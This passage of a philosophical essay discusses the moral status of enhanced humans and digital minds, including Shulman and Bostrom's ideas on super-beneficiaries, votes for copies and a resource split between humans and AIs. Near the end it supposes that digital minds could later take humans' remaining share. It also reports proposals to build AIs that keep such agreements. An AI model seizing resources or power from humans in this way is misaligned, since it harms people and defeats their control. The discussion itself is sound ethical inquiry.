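A second difficulty is that persons already seem to be inviolable, which leaves no obvious room for a higher status. Agar answers with an argument from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Most people would accept sacrificing a few workers at a nuclear plant if it were the only way to save a town, so our protection has limits, and a post-person's might have fewer. It could be right to sacrifice one ordinary person to save a certain number of others, but wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number.

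Buchanan also asks what the higher threshold would be, since nobody can describe it. Agar thinks we should expect this. If post-persons owe their status to a kind of reasoning we lack, we can't properly understand that reasoning, because anyone who properly understood it could do it and would qualify for the same status. He suggests we should defer to sincere beings with much better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1.

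This is the least convincing part of Agar's case. A patient student can check the proof that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but by Agar's own account we couldn't follow an enhanced person's reasons for concluding that she outranks us. She also gains a great deal from that conclusion, while a mathematician gains nothing from the proof. Her sincerity would be little protection, since aristocrats and slave owners often sincerely believed they were superior. His argument shows that a higher status is possible, but Buchanan seems right to withhold belief until someone can say more about it.

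Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no duty to bring them into existence. Douglas (2013) rejects Buchanan's response but offers another. He argues that ordinary people might lose some of their protection from justified harm, but that this needn't make the distribution of protection worse across all beings, because post-persons would have it too. This might satisfy an impartial observer, but it gives little comfort to the people who lose protection.

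The dispute extends beyond gene editing, since Agar considers both biotechnology and cybernetics. A linked or emulated person would already have a person's moral status, so the only question would be whether she could gain a higher one. With an AI, we would first have to decide whether it has any moral status. On the Kantian view, a system that could reason about its duties and answer for its actions might qualify. If moral status requires feelings, an AI could be cleverer than everyone alive and still have no moral claims of its own. It could nevertheless make its owners very powerful, because power doesn't depend on moral status.

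### What digital minds would be owed

A mind can have very large moral claims without having a higher moral status than humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) distinguishes a "super-patient", whose interests count for more than a human's, from a "super-beneficiary", which gets far more well-being out of the same resources. It mostly discusses super-beneficiaries, because the argument about them needs only the less controversial assumption that some digital minds could matter as much as we do.

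"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways that a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. It might need few resources to live, think quickly, feel more intense pleasure or want things that are very easy to provide. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Giving that energy to the digital minds would support 120 times as much life, which is a strong argument for doing so when energy is scarce. Similarly, if every new copy of a digital mind had a right to an equal universal basic income, the money would soon run out or the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive.

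Votes would be even harder to share. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would outvote a country of 50 million human voters by six to one. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies might have to share her own vote with them. They also imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit the number of babies or require parents to set aside money for their care first. If such rules would be fair to humans, similar rules might be fair to digital minds.

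Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. An emulated nurse would therefore matter as much as her original, and so would each of her copies. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some AIs are so unlike us that we owe them something different, but this can't justify treating an emulation worse, since an emulation thinks and feels much as a human does.

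Early emulations would hardly be super-beneficiaries, though. At $40,000 an hour, keeping one alive would cost far more than keeping a human alive, so an impartial planner with a limited budget would favour the humans. That would change only if emulations became thousands of times cheaper. Gene-edited people barely raise the problem, because each of them eats about as much as anyone else and has one vote. A brain-linked group might raise a different problem, because it isn't obvious whether a hundred people who merged into a single mind should keep a hundred votes or have one.

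Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a world with vast numbers of happy digital minds, in which the digital minds get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. Someone who cares only about total welfare would lose almost nothing by this. Humans could also do very well, because an economy run by digital minds might be so large that 0.01 per cent of it would be far more than humans have now. The economy would have to grow to 10,000 times its present size for that share to equal today's total.

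Making the arrangement last would be harder. Once digital minds outnumber humans and think faster, they could decide to take the 0.01 per cent left to humans as well. Shulman and Bostrom suggest ensuring that a large majority of digital minds want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. Many people would object to parents who edited a child's genes to make her defer to someone else, but Shulman and Bostrom think the case is different for an AI, because its programmers have to give it some preferences and there may be no natural default.

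That reasoning doesn't extend to emulations, which begin with a particular human's preferences. Changing those preferences to protect other people would mean altering someone's mind, and that person could reasonably refuse. Ordinary people could ask edited people and emulations to promise to respect their rights, and could write those rights into law, but they would have to rely on the stronger side to keep its word. An AI's builders, by contrast, could try to make it want to keep the agreement, if they knew how.
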